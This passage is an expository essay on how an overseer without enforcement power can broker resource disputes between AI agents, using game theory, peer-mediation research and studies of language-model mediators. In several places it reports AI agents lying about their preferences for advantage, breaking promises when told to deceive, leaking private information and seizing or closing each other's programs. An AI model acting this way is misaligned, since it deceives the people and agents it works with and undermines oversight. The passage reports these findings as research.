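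Another experiment is somewhat more favorable to blurring. *Mediated Talk* (Blume, Lai and Lim, 2019) tested an idea that the economist Roger Myerson illustrated with a messenger pigeon that sometimes gets lost. If no pigeon arrives, the receiver can't tell whether it got lost or was never sent, so a sender with something to hide has cover and doesn't need to lie. In the experiment, a computer garbled one of two possible messages half the time. More senders revealed the truth than with direct messages, and payoffs rose moderately. The researchers chose a rule that gave receivers a clear reason to follow it, instead of the theoretically best rule, which would have left them indifferent. However, only one player in each pair had a secret, and no fight was possible.

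### Agents that reason more strictly than people

AI agents that calculate carefully could do better or worse than the students at Columbia. If each were certain that the others were honest and would accept equal splits, they could reach the 1 in 7. But if they expected even a little lying, they would refuse the equal splits that people mostly accepted. So an overseer can't assume that more capable agents will make mediation more successful.

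So far, language models don't fit either description well. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two small models bid under rules that made it best to bid their true value. One did so in all 30 trials and the other in only 1. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents lied about their preferences under a procedure that rewards lying, and they often got better partners as a result. They also lied under another procedure, where lying often left them worse off.

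*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tested eight models in a game where an adviser wants the listener to choose a higher number than is good for the listener. In theory, the adviser should be vague. The models instead gave the true number plus a fixed amount, which a listener could subtract. But when the prompt stated how many vague categories the theory calls for, the strongest reasoning model worked out the right ones and used them in 84% to 99% of its messages. Models may therefore be able to reason strategically but not do so until prompted. An overseer has to publish its rule to make its commitment believable, and publishing it may prompt agents to reason strategically.

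Casella and colleagues suggest changing the mediator's rule so that each side has a definite reason to follow it. In the worked example, the overseer could propose an equal split to 20% of mixed pairs and 31% of strong pairs. A weak side would then earn 0.444 by being honest and 0.439 by lying, and a strong side offered an equal split would expect 0.494 from fighting, less than the split gives it. Conflict would be slightly more frequent than under the best rule, but a few liars would no longer make the mediation fail.

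| Rule | Conflict if everyone is honest | Share of weak sides that can lie before strong ones refuse equal splits |
|---|---|---|
| Blurring rule | 14% | None |
| Blurring rule with a margin | 17% | 19% |
| Revealing rule | 21% | 71% |

At Columbia, 43% of weak players didn't admit to being weak when the computer used blurring. If agents behave the same way, an overseer should use the revealing rule. It could try blurring with a margin if it found from its records that agents rarely lied to it. Even then, strong agents might refuse equal splits because each expected the other to refuse, so the overseer would also have to check how often they accept.

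### Secrets that leak

Blurring fails if B learns in some other way that A is weak, for example because A reveals it. In one negotiation in *MAGPIE* (2025), a test of how well agents guard private information, an agent running on GPT-5 revealed its character's financial hardship, while one running on GPT-4 did not reveal its strict $20 limit. An overseer should therefore ask both agents not to discuss their strength with each other during the mediation, though it can't stop them.

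B may also infer A's position from its behaviour. Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, points out that the size and timing of an agent's concessions can reveal its private limits. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, adding randomness to the offers made guesses about these limits 43% to 50% less accurate, while more than 90% of negotiations still succeeded. An overseer's behaviour could also reveal what it knows, for instance if it took longer to propose an equal split to a mixed pair than to two strong agents. It should therefore send all its proposals after the same delay and in the same words.

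The overseer can read logs, which may give it an advantage over the mediator in the model. If the logs reliably show whether each agent has a watchdog, agents gain nothing by lying about it. The overseer can then propose 0.64 to 0.36 to every mixed pair and an equal split to every other pair, and no dispute has to end in a fight, provided that both agents believe its findings. The elaborate rules are for cases where an agent's strength depends on something the overseer can't see, such as its owner's spare machines.

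### Letting some conflicts happen

An overseer that follows any of these rules has to abandon some disputes that it could probably have settled. Under the blurring rule, it abandons more than half of all disputes between strong agents. An operator could accept this if a fight wastes a few hours of computing, but not if it might destroy the only copy of somebody's data. The rules also cover whole populations of disputes, so the operator can't judge them by one fight that a proposal would have prevented. The model treats each side's strength as fixed, although the prospect of mediation could change how much strength agents build.

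Making fights less destructive can make mediation harder. Suppose that better backups halve the damage, so that a fight leaves 0.9 instead of 0.8, and a strong side still gets 80% of what remains against a weak one. Strong sides then demand more, and weak sides risk less by pretending to be strong. Even under the best mediation rule, 60% of disputes now end in a fight. The average loss per dispute roughly doubles, from 0.029 to 0.060, even though each fight destroys half as much. An overseer that both protects targets and brokers deals should therefore check whether its protection is undermining its brokering.

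Once two sides have reached their own deal, a mediator can offer improvements without threatening to withdraw. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, a system built on GPT-4.1 interviewed each side privately after they had agreed, then proposed a revised deal that replaced the original only if both accepted. Both sides accepted 87% of the time, and they were 0.74 points more satisfied on a seven-point scale than pairs who kept their first deal.

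Yang and Nyarko argue that people can safely be candid once they have a first deal. A buyer with an urgent deadline hides it while the price is open, because the seller could hold out for more, but the seller can't use it once the price is fixed. The revisions rarely changed the price and mostly added other terms. The participants knew they weren't competing with each other for their bonus, which made candour easier, and 25 people never reached a first deal for the system to improve. For A and B, the method would begin after they had agreed who gets the processor at which hours. The overseer could then ask each in private what else would help, and might learn that A would lend B its copy of the training data in return for an earlier finish.

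## Brokering by changing what each side gains

A mediator that finds the right split can settle many disputes, but it has little to offer if each side gains by seizing no matter what the other does. In the processor payoffs, each agent gets 3 if they respect each other and 1 if both seize. If only one seizes, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that neither conversation nor a third party's recommendations can solve such a dilemma for rational players, because seizing remains each player's best choice. An overseer can instead add a payment that makes respect worth more, or offer to act for both agents at once.

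### A promise that costs nothing

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2004), in *K-Implementation*, studied an outsider that can only promise the players money for particular outcomes. The players believe it will keep its word, but it can't change the rules, forbid an action or make anybody pay.

In their example, two agents each choose between a fast machine and a slow one. An agent alone on the fast machine gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same machine, each gets half its usual value. With agent 1's payoff first, the results are:

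| | Agent 2 uses the fast machine | Agent 2 uses the slow machine |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 uses the fast machine | 3, 3 | 6, 4 |
| Agent 1 uses the slow machine | 4, 6 | 2, 2 |

Using different machines is an equilibrium whichever agent gets the fast one, but neither agent knows which arrangement the other expects. In another equilibrium, both choose at random, each taking the fast machine 80% of the time, and they collide in 68% of rounds.

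The outsider promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both agents use the fast machine, and promises agent 2 a payment of 10 if both use the slow one. Agent 1 now prefers the fast machine whatever agent 2 does, since it gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 uses the fast machine and 6 instead of 2 if agent 2 uses the slow one. Agent 2 now prefers the slow machine, where it gets 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 uses the fast machine and 12 instead of 6 if agent 1 uses the slow one. The agents therefore choose different machines, so the outsider owes nothing.

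Promises this large could backfire if the agents can talk to each other. They would collect a total of 16 if both used the fast machine, compared with 10 if they used different machines, so agent 1 could pay agent 2 to collide with it. Promises of 2 and 5 would steer each agent just as well, and the agents would collect at most 9 in total from a collision. An overseer should therefore promise only slightly more than the minimum needed.

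The arrangement also favours agent 1, which gets 6 while agent 2 gets 4. Monderer and Tennenholtz prove that an outsider with a suitable signalling device can steer players to any correlated equilibrium at no cost. In such an equilibrium, each player receives a signal about what to do, and nobody gains by ignoring it. An overseer could toss a coin every day to decide who gets the fast machine, so that each agent averages 5.

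### What respect costs

Monderer and Tennenholtz also worked out the lowest price of steering players to any one outcome. For each player, take the most it could get by changing only its own action and subtract what it gets in the desired outcome. The price is the sum of these temptations:

k(z) = Σᵢ [maxₓ Uᵢ(x, z₋ᵢ) − Uᵢ(zᵢ, z₋ᵢ)]

Here z is the desired outcome, Uᵢ is player i's payoff, x is any action open to player i, and z₋ᵢ is the other players' actions in z. The price is zero exactly when z is an equilibrium, because then no player can gain by switching to another action.

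Mutual respect for running jobs isn't an equilibrium, because each agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by seizing. To remove that incentive, the overseer must pay each agent 1 when both respect running jobs, for a total of 2. Promising payments for other outcomes can't reduce this total, because each agent would still gain by seizing while the other respects running jobs.

Suppose that the overseer promises a respectful agent 1 if the other agent also respects, and 2 if the other agent seizes. The payoffs become:

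| | B respects | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A respects | 4, 4 | 2, 4 |
| A seizes | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

An agent now does better by respecting if the other seizes, and equally well either way if the other respects. A slightly larger payment would make respecting the better choice in both cases. The overseer spends 2 to move the agents from mutual seizure, worth 2 in total, to mutual respect, worth 6 before the payments. That is worthwhile for an operator that cares about both jobs, but the overseer has to pay again every time the agents meet.

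The calculation assumes that the overseer can see what each agent does and knows what it would gain by seizing. B has a reason to overstate that gain if doing so earns it a larger payment. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that steering players for free is generally impossible when they have private information, though they found exceptions among certain auctions. Regularly paying agents to hold back may also encourage them to make threats.

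### Letting the agents pay each other

An outsider has to spend 2 because it can give money but not take any. The agents can avoid this cost by promising to pay each other. In an example from *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012), one player in a Prisoner's Dilemma offers the other 2 for cooperating. The player that made the offer still prefers to defect, but once the other player makes an offer in return, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium.

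If A and B each promise the other 2 for respecting a running job, the processor payoffs become:

| | B respects | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| A respects | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A seizes | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Respecting is now better whatever the other agent does. If both respect, their payments cancel out, so neither loses anything. An agent that seizes must pay the victim half of the 4 it gains.

Both agents must accept the whole contract. Tewolde and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that payments that each player promises unilaterally do not produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An overseer can help by drafting the contract, asking each agent whether it accepts, and reporting afterwards whether each respected the other's job.

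### What the peacemaker stands to gain

If the overseer has to spend its own resources, somebody needs a reason to provide them. Halevy and Halali (2015) studied that motive with the Peacemaker Game in *Selfish third parties act as peacemakers by transforming conflicts and promoting cooperation*. Two disputants each choose whether to cooperate or compete, and a third party chooses whether to intervene. Intervening adds side payments to the disputants' game, but it also puts the third party's earnings at risk by making them depend on what the disputants do.

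Across six experiments, both individuals and groups cooperated more in disputes when a third party could intervene. They also cooperated more often than third parties intervened, so the prospect of help may have been enough to get some disputants to cooperate. Third parties intervened much more often when doing so was less risky, and everyone benefited.

*What Makes Third Parties Intervene in a Conflict?* (Lee, 2015) describes one of the studies, which assigned 506 people to the roles of disputant and third party. Some third parties could only gain by intervening, some could only lose, some could do either, and some earned a fixed amount. More than 80% of those who could only gain intervened, compared with less than 8% of those who could only lose. Halevy and Halali also asked 206 employees about a conflict they had witnessed between colleagues. Those who had stayed out saw more to lose and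 less to gain from intervening than those who had stepped in, though some may have been justifying their choice afterwards.

An overseer with a budget faces a similar calculation. Suppose a peaceful server is worth 3 to its operator and the overseer makes the promises described above. If A and B both respect, the operator pays 2 and gains 1 overall. If one of them seizes anyway, the operator pays the victim 2 and gets nothing in return. If these are the only likely results, the promises are worth making when the chance of mutual respect is above two thirds. The operator could remove the risk by paying only when both agents respect, but then an agent that respects alone goes back to getting 0, and mutual seizure is again an equilibrium.

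What the third party is paid for also matters. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports that people cooperated less when third parties profited from punishing. The people who stood to benefit from cooperation still tended to choose paid punishers, and that choice cut their expected earnings by nearly 20%. An operator should therefore judge an overseer by how conflicts end rather than by how often it steps in.

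The Peacemaker Game only partly applies to an overseer without enforcement power. Lee describes third parties as rewarding cooperation and punishing competition, but such an overseer can only offer the rewards. In a related simulation by Song, Guo and colleagues (2021), *Third party interventions mitigate conflicts on interdependent networks*, third parties could earn a fee for replacing the disputants' Prisoner's Dilemma with a milder game. Cooperation and intervention reinforced each other, but the third parties imposed the new game on the disputants, which an overseer without enforcement power could not do.

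### A mediator that agents can choose to use

An overseer without money can still change the agents' incentives if they let it act for them. For the processor, it could publish this plan:

- If A and B both delegate, the mediator makes both respect running jobs.
- If only one delegates, the mediator seizes the processor on that agent's behalf.
- If neither delegates, the mediator does nothing.

Each agent now has three options:

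| | B respects | B seizes | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A respects** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| **A seizes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

A never does worse by delegating than by seizing. If B respects or seizes, A gets the same either way, and if B also delegates, A gets 3 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so neither has to trust the other, only the mediator. But cooperation isn't guaranteed, because if A expects B to seize, it gains nothing by delegating, and both may continue to seize.

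In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) tested whether a mediator could learn by trial and error how to act for agents that delegate to it. They trained two agents to maximise their own rewards in a Prisoner's Dilemma and trained the mediator to maximise the combined reward of the agents that delegated. The agents cooperated less than 1% of the time without the mediator, but delegated to it about 96% of the time when it was available. The mediator learned to cooperate on behalf of both agents 98% of the time when both delegated, but to cooperate only about 1% of the time when it acted for just one.

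Larger groups are harder to help because an agent can profit from the others' cooperation without joining in. Suppose that three agents each have one unit to keep or put into a pool, and that the pool doubles before all three share it equally. If all contribute, each ends up with 2 units. If only two contribute, they end up with 4/3 each, and the one that stays out ends up with 7/3. A mediator that contributes for any two agents that delegate to it therefore gives the third a reason to stay out.

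Ivanov and colleagues solved this by making the mediator less generous to incomplete groups. If it contributes for two agents only 75% of the time, the outsider's expected gain falls to 0.75 × 4/3 = 1, which is no more than it would get by joining. They trained one mediator only to maximise the total for those that joined, and another that also had to make joining worthwhile for each agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' rewards were:

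| Number of agents | No mediator | Mediator that maximises the total | Mediator that also makes joining worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.652 | 0.891 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.827 |
| 25 | 0.000 | 0.014 | 0.817 |

An overseer could face the same problem if many agents share a reserve of memory. The overseer should release less of its members' memory to the reserve while some agents stay outside, even though that makes the members slightly worse off for a time.

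### A mediator that doesn't punish outsiders

Under the plan for the processor, if A delegates and B does not, the overseer itself may have to close B's program. A would have closed it on its own, but an overseer that closes programs will find it hard to remain a trusted third party.

Some mediators in the theoretical literature use those who delegate to hurt those who don't. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis et al., 2021) illustrates this with a restaurant booking service. If one diner refuses to let the service choose, it sends everyone else to that diner's restaurant so that most of them can't get a table. This is coercion by almost any definition, and it also hurts the diners who delegated.

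Their alternative, the Pareto mediator, asks each agent for an action and for permission to change it. It changes actions only for agents who gave permission, and only if none of them ends up worse off than under the submitted actions. On the server, if A and B both submitted "seize" and gave permission, the mediator would make both respect, and each would get 3 instead of 1. If only A gave permission, the mediator would change nothing, so the overseer would never have to close B's program.

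Giving the mediator permission can never hurt a player when there are only two, but with more players, staying out is sometimes better. McAleer and colleagues compared the two designs in several simulations. In one, two learning agents could eat apples, clean a river so that more apples would grow, or fire a beam at each other. The agents learned to delegate to the Pareto mediator every time, but never learned to delegate to the punishing one. When one agent tried the punishing mediator, the other usually had not, and both did badly.

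The restaurant simulation tested what happens when a mediator misjudges what people want. It used reviews from Massachusetts to predict which of 300 restaurants each diner would like. When the predictions were accurate, the Pareto mediator did nearly as well as a planner that assigned everybody a table. When the predictions missed diners' strong preferences, the mediator did much better than the planner, which sent people to places they disliked. Diners could turn down the mediator's choices if they didn't like them. Similarly, an overseer that doesn't fully understand A's and B's tasks may do less damage if A and B can refuse its help.

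### How language models use these mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues compared several mechanisms using six language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They tested every combination of models in four games and told each model to maximise its own points.

The games were the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who can share the returns or keep them. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each of two sellers gains by slightly undercutting the other, and this continues until both charge the minimum.

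For mediation, each model proposed a plan, the models voted, and each then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator. They chose contracts the same way. The table shows average welfare, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. The last column shows a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn the most.

| Mechanism | Average across the six models | After users switch |
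|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, showing a partner's past actions | 0.32 | Not measured |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 0.23 | Not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The weak results for reputation are a problem for an overseer that hopes to prevent conflict by telling agents how others have behaved. Longer records made the models less cooperative. The models even cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history.

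How well mediation worked depended heavily on the model. Both versions of Gemini and Claude scored between 0.85 and 0.87 with mediation, while Qwen scored 0.58 and GPT-4o only 0.24. Qwen and GPT-4o often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best option but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". GPT-4o dates from 2024 and all six models are older than today's strongest, so current agents may use a mediator more reliably.

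Contracts were easier to use but riskier. A mediator can only choose among the outcomes the game already contains, whereas a contract can move any amount from one player to another. Claude averaged 0.85 points in the public goods game with contracts, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everybody had defected. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". Before each agent signs, an overseer could help by working out how many points that agent would have to give up in the worst case.

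The overseer could also write the plan instead of leaving it to the agents. Delegating was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the mediators that the models proposed in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the trust game, and under a smaller share in the other two games. One good proposal was often enough for the whole group, so an overseer that supplies a sound plan might spare the agents a step that some of them get wrong.

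### Whether a guarantee is hidden enforcement

The software in CoopEval carried out every plan and made every payment. On a real server, somebody would have to guarantee both, which suggests that delegation and contracts tacitly rely on enforcement. Theorists often assume such a guarantor. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* leaves the payments to a legal contract or a trusted third party. *Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes players as in effect handing their actions to a third party, which ensures that they carry out the deal and transfer the money.

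The objection is weakest against the overseer's promises to pay from its own budget. These promises bind only the overseer, so A and B can still do as they like. The overseer can deposit the money with a payment service in advance.

This objection is stronger against delegation. Ivanov and colleagues assume that an agent can't hand over its move and then secretly make a different one. On the server, A and B would have to give up the logins that let them close each other's programs, at least for one night. The overseer could then stop either of them from seizing the processor. In a repeated version of the pool game with three agents, the mediator that made joining worthwhile scored 0.48 if agents could leave after every step, and 0.99 if they had to stay for ten. So a mediator can succeed partly because agents can't easily back out. Still, the mediator has this power only over agents that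 accepted a published plan, and only until their commitment ends.

Agents might do without a mediator by delegating to programs that read each other's code before choosing an action. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* describes a theory of this kind. A's program could leave B's job alone if B's program would do the same for A's. But someone would still have to make sure that the programs A and B show each other are the ones that run.

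Contracts between the agents are the most vulnerable to the objection. An agent that has seized the processor owes its victim 2 and would rather keep the 2. In theory, if side payments aren't binding, nobody offers anything and conflict always follows. In the laboratory experiment in *Make Him an Offer He Can't Refuse*, binding payments reduced conflict, although 30% of those who received a binding offer turned it down. Non-binding payments also left people better off than the theory predicts, but by less.

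AI agents may be less dependable. When Tirapongprasert and colleagues told agents to deceive, the agents broke most of their promises. An overseer that relies on contracts should therefore keep each payment too small to be worth withholding, or admit that someone else is enforcing the deal.

### A price for one night's memory

Suppose B needs 40 gigabytes for eight hours tonight. The processor has 20 free, and A could release another 20 from ten in the evening until six in the morning. Renting a similar processor elsewhere would cost B's owner $24, and moving the data another $6. A's few night-time users would get slower replies, which A's owner counts as a cost of $8. If B's owner pays A's owner any price between $8 and $30, both are better off.

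The overseer proposes $16, or $2 an hour. A's owner gains $8 and B's owner gains $14. If the overseer sets the price before it learns anything about their costs and accepts only a yes or a no, neither agent can improve its terms by exaggerating. But some good deals fail. For example, if the slower replies cost A's owner $20, A would refuse $16 even though B could have paid $25.

Hourly payments make most of the deal self-enforcing. Lending the memory earns A $2 an hour and costs it $1, so A wants to continue. B saves its progress every hour and pays in advance for the next one. If A takes the memory back early, B loses at most an hour's work and $2. If B stops paying, A has still been paid for all the time it lent the memory, provided that B leaves when the last paid hour ends.

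A and B come into conflict if B hasn't finished when A's users return at six o'clock. Another hour on the processor is worth $3 to B but costs A's owner $10. The overseer can give B a reason to leave by offering it a $4 bonus from the overseer's own budget, or by arranging for B to pay a $4 deposit in advance that goes to A if B stays.

| Arrangement | B leaves at six | B stays an hour | Cost to the overseer if B leaves |
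|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | +$3 | $0 |
| $4 bonus | +$4 | +$3 | $4 |
| $4 deposit | $0 | −$1 | $0 |

Both arrangements make leaving worth $1 more to B than staying. The bonus gives the overseer no power to punish B, but it costs the overseer about $120 a month if the agents repeat the deal every night. The deposit costs nothing if B leaves on time, but whoever holds it can take money from B, which is a small power to punish. If the owners agree to that, a payment service should hold the deposit and release it according to a test both have approved, such as whether the memory is free at six. The owners should also raise the deposit to $10, so that if B has a reason to stay that is urgent enough to give it up, A's owner gets back what the extra hour cost.

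## Conducting a mediation from first contact to follow-up

An overseer with a fair price or a workable schedule in mind still has to get agents A and B to discuss it. Human mediators follow a fairly standard procedure for this, which many schools teach to children. Researchers have also tested language models as mediators, though mostly in disputes between people or between models playing people. The closest test to mediation among AI agents with their own tasks took place on a simulated power grid.

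### How pupils mediate between pupils

In peer mediation, pupils help other pupils settle quarrels. The mediators often get only 10 to 15 hours of training and have no power to punish their classmates, so they are in much the same position as an overseer. Suppose that two pupils fight over the only good football at break. A session usually goes like this:

1. The mediator asks both pupils whether they want to take part, and either can say no.
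2. They agree on ground rules, such as not interrupting, and the mediator promises to keep the conversation confidential.
3. Each pupil describes what happened, and the mediator repeats it back to check that it is right.
4. The mediator asks why each of them wants the ball. One is practising for a trial on Friday, and the other wants to join a game.
5. The pupils suggest solutions without having to commit to any of them.
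6. They choose one and write down who will do what, and when.
7. A week later, the mediator asks both whether the agreement is working.

Peer mediation isn't recommended for bullying, because one side has too much power over the other. An overseer should be similarly careful about using mediation if agent B can shut down agent A and A can do nothing in return. A may then accept a bad deal just to keep running.

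### Agreements and later behaviour

Peer mediators seem to settle most of the quarrels that reach them, but it is harder to show that pupils behave differently afterwards. A 2003 meta-analysis by Burrell, Zirbel and Allen combined 43 quantitative studies. Pupils who trained as mediators learned more about handling conflict and came to see it less negatively, and their grades improved. Peer mediation had a correlation of 0.44 with better opinions of the school's atmosphere but only −0.09 with the number of conflicts, so it would explain less than 1% of the variation in that number. Each correlation comes from just four studies.

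Garcia, Sinclair and colleagues (2006), in *Conflict resolution and peer mediation*, reviewed ten studies that compared pupils in a programme with pupils outside it. The results were mixed, according to *Conflict resolution*, a summary by the EPPI Centre, the London research centre involved in the review. In one programme, boys still had fewer suspensions a year later, but pupils' aggression had hardly changed. In another, across eight schools, researchers found no effect on fights, injuries or threats. Three related studies of conflict-resolution lessons found benefits on every measure, but the reviewers could not determine what peer mediation itself contributed.

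Few researchers have followed the quarrelling pupils themselves. For *Evaluation of a School-Based Peer Mediation Program*, Ridley questioned such pupils before and after mediation. Afterwards, they chose less aggressive responses to imaginary conflicts, but their beliefs about retaliation hadn't changed and they approved more of aggression in general. The study relied on the pupils' own answers, so it can't show whether anyone fought less.

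AI agents may change even less than pupils, who remember the session. If B starts every task with an empty memory, yesterday's agreement has no effect unless somebody adds it to B's instructions or to notes B reads. So step 6 must include deciding where to store the agreement, and step 7 must include checking that the next copy of B has read it.

### Leading without authority

Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 professionals, with an average of 13.6 years' experience, who described doing a lot of work before the parties meet. All said that a case suits mediation mainly if both parties are willing to take part. The professionals then explain the process and set an agenda, often together with the parties. Some pay attention to the layout of the room or bring snacks. These preparations help them lead the conversation even though they can't decide its result.

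An overseer also has to find out whether A and B have permission to agree to anything. One mediator, Ivy, had a case reopen a year later because one spouse had not yet reviewed the agreement with a lawyer and would not sign it. On a server, A might promise 20 gigabytes of memory that its owner never allowed it to give away.

Representatives can also prevent a settlement that the people they represent would accept. Noah, who mediates between businesses, described lawyers who arrived ready to fight the case in court. When this happens, Noah turns to the most reasonable executive in the room. A and B are representatives too, so if B keeps repeating that it must train its model tonight, the overseer should try to reach B's user, who may be happy to have the model by morning.

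Thirteen of the 21 mediators talk to each side separately, which lets people admit things they would not say in front of an opponent. Seventeen ask open questions to find out why a party wants what it demands. Ella explained this with a textbook story about two people who quarrel over an orange. If one wants the pulp and the other wants the rind, both can have everything they need, but cutting the orange in half gives each only half of what they need. Similarly, B might demand A's machine when it only needs the copy of the training data stored there.

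Eleven mediators check whether a proposed deal is realistic. Juan, for example, asks people whether they could pay what they are offering. An overseer can often use the logs to check whether an agent could deliver what it offers. If agent A offers 20 gigabytes of memory overnight, the overseer can look up how much A used on each of the past seven nights.

Mediators differ over whether to propose solutions. Those who handle business disputes and small claims tend to be more directive, while those who handle divorces and workplace disputes mostly leave solutions to the parties. Lina described a case in which an AI system suggested a settlement figure, and the negotiation became anchored to it and stalled. An overseer may reduce this risk by offering several packages instead of a single figure.

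### Language models as mediators

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compares AI mediators with untrained human ones. In its scenario, a buyer thinks an online seller sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller thinks the buyer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. GPT-4o always played the buyer, and 164 people played the seller.

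The AI mediator consisted of two models. After each message, GPT-5 mini rated the need to intervene from one to ten, and the larger GPT-5 wrote a message if the rating was above seven. Both the human and the AI mediators could see how much each side cared about each issue.

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended without a deal | 47% | 58% | 54% |
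| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | None |
| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | None |

The differences in the share of disputes that ended without a deal could easily be due to chance (p = .53). The AI mediator had a clearer effect on emotions. On a scale from 0 to 1, negative emotion in the seller's messages fell from 0.24 just before the AI spoke to 0.18 just after, while human mediators brought no significant change. These scores are rough because another language model assigned them. Its ratings agreed moderately with people's for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for sadness (0.10) or fear (0.03).

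For A and B, the trade-offs probably matter more than the calmer tone. Each side in the experiment divided 100 points among four issues according to how much it cared about each. The buyer gave 57 points to getting a refund and 14 to keeping its bad review online. Suppose a seller gives 70 points to having that review removed and 10 to each of the other issues, including refusing the refund. If the seller gives a full refund and the buyer removes the review, the buyer gains 57 points and the seller gains 70.

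Hale and Gratch measured the scope for such trades as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two sides' lists of priorities, so it is 0 if both sides have the same priorities and 1 if they care about entirely different things. It is 0.59 for the seller in this example, but only 0.08 for a seller with the average priorities in the experiment. As the scope for trade grew, the two sides' combined points rose more with AI mediators than with human ones, although this result narrowly missed significance (p = .056).

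The AI mediator may have done better because its proposals were specific. It offered packages such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping, while one human mediator told the two sides that they would both have to compromise. An overseer should likewise propose exact hours and amounts of memory. The experiment doesn't show that AI would do better than a trained mediator, or that it would have the same effect if both disputants were human.

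### When to speak and when to stop

*ProMediate* tests how a mediator's timing affects six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School, with language models playing the participants. It compares a mediator given simple instructions with one that first looks for misunderstandings, negative emotions, poor reasoning and breakdowns in communication. Another model scored the agreement among the participants throughout each conversation. The table shows the rise in agreement, in percentage points, from the first ten turns to the last ten.

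| Participants' style | No mediator | Simple mediator | Mediator that looks for problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |

The researchers conclude that active mediation is most useful in hard disputes and can get in the way in easy ones, but their figures only partly support this. The more active mediator added nearly four points among both competing and accommodating participants. It did harm only among participants who were putting off difficult topics, perhaps because it raised those topics too soon. Each figure is an average of just 30 conversations, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

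In one exercise, agreement rose twice as much with o4-mini as with Claude Sonnet 4, though o4-mini took 5.5 seconds to respond to a drop in agreement and Claude Sonnet 4 took 2.4. But an overseer may not have five seconds if B is about to close A's program. It could have a small, fast model ask B to wait a minute while a slower one works out a proposal, much as Hale and Gratch divided the work between two models.

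A good intervention may not bring quick agreement. In *ProMediate*, a language model rated how well each of the mediator's messages addressed the problem. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.01) with how the trend in agreement changed over the next five turns. Some participants rejected even good suggestions, and some good questions brought hidden disagreements into the open. An overseer shouldn't abandon a useful question just because the next few replies are less friendly.

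Mediators can also settle too early. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 972 Chinese mediation cases in published books, again with language models playing the parties. The mediator could choose among 11 strategies, such as asking someone to consider the other side's view or bringing in a friend who could help. A trained mediator settled 91% of the test cases, compared with 68% when it picked strategies at random.

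Some AI mediators got parties to agree before addressing all their claims, which Wei and colleagues call a short-cut resolution. To detect such resolutions, they also measured how far each party's attitude moved on a four-step scale. The trained mediator reached the most agreements but moved attitudes by only 0.99 steps on average. A mediator that received advice from another model, but no special training, settled 77% of cases and moved attitudes by 1.09 steps. Wei and colleagues attribute the trained mediator's smaller shift to its training, which did not specifically reward changes in attitude.

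Parties can also accept a settlement they don't much like. In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, simulated parties told to accommodate each other accepted the result in 97% of cases, but their average satisfaction was only 53 out of 100. Parties told to collaborate accepted 99% of results and averaged 61 in satisfaction. AI agents trained to be helpful could easily resemble the accommodating parties, so before closing a mediation, an overseer should compare the agreement with everything each side originally asked for.

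The same simulation provides some evidence for following the full procedure, which had five stages: sharing the facts, stating positions, developing options, bargaining and closing. Leaving out any one stage made the results noticeably worse, while adding more rounds of bargaining helped only slightly.

### Direct talks, a mediator or a fixed procedure

In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, a cost-cutting agent and a reserve agent controlled a simulated power grid rather than playing people. The researchers ran 20 trials each of direct negotiation, mediation by a third language model, and a fixed procedure.

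Both the mediator and the procedure combined the agents' proposals into an average that gave more weight to an agent willing to move. In the procedure, an agent's weight was:

weight = distance of its first proposal from the last average / distance of its current proposal from the last average

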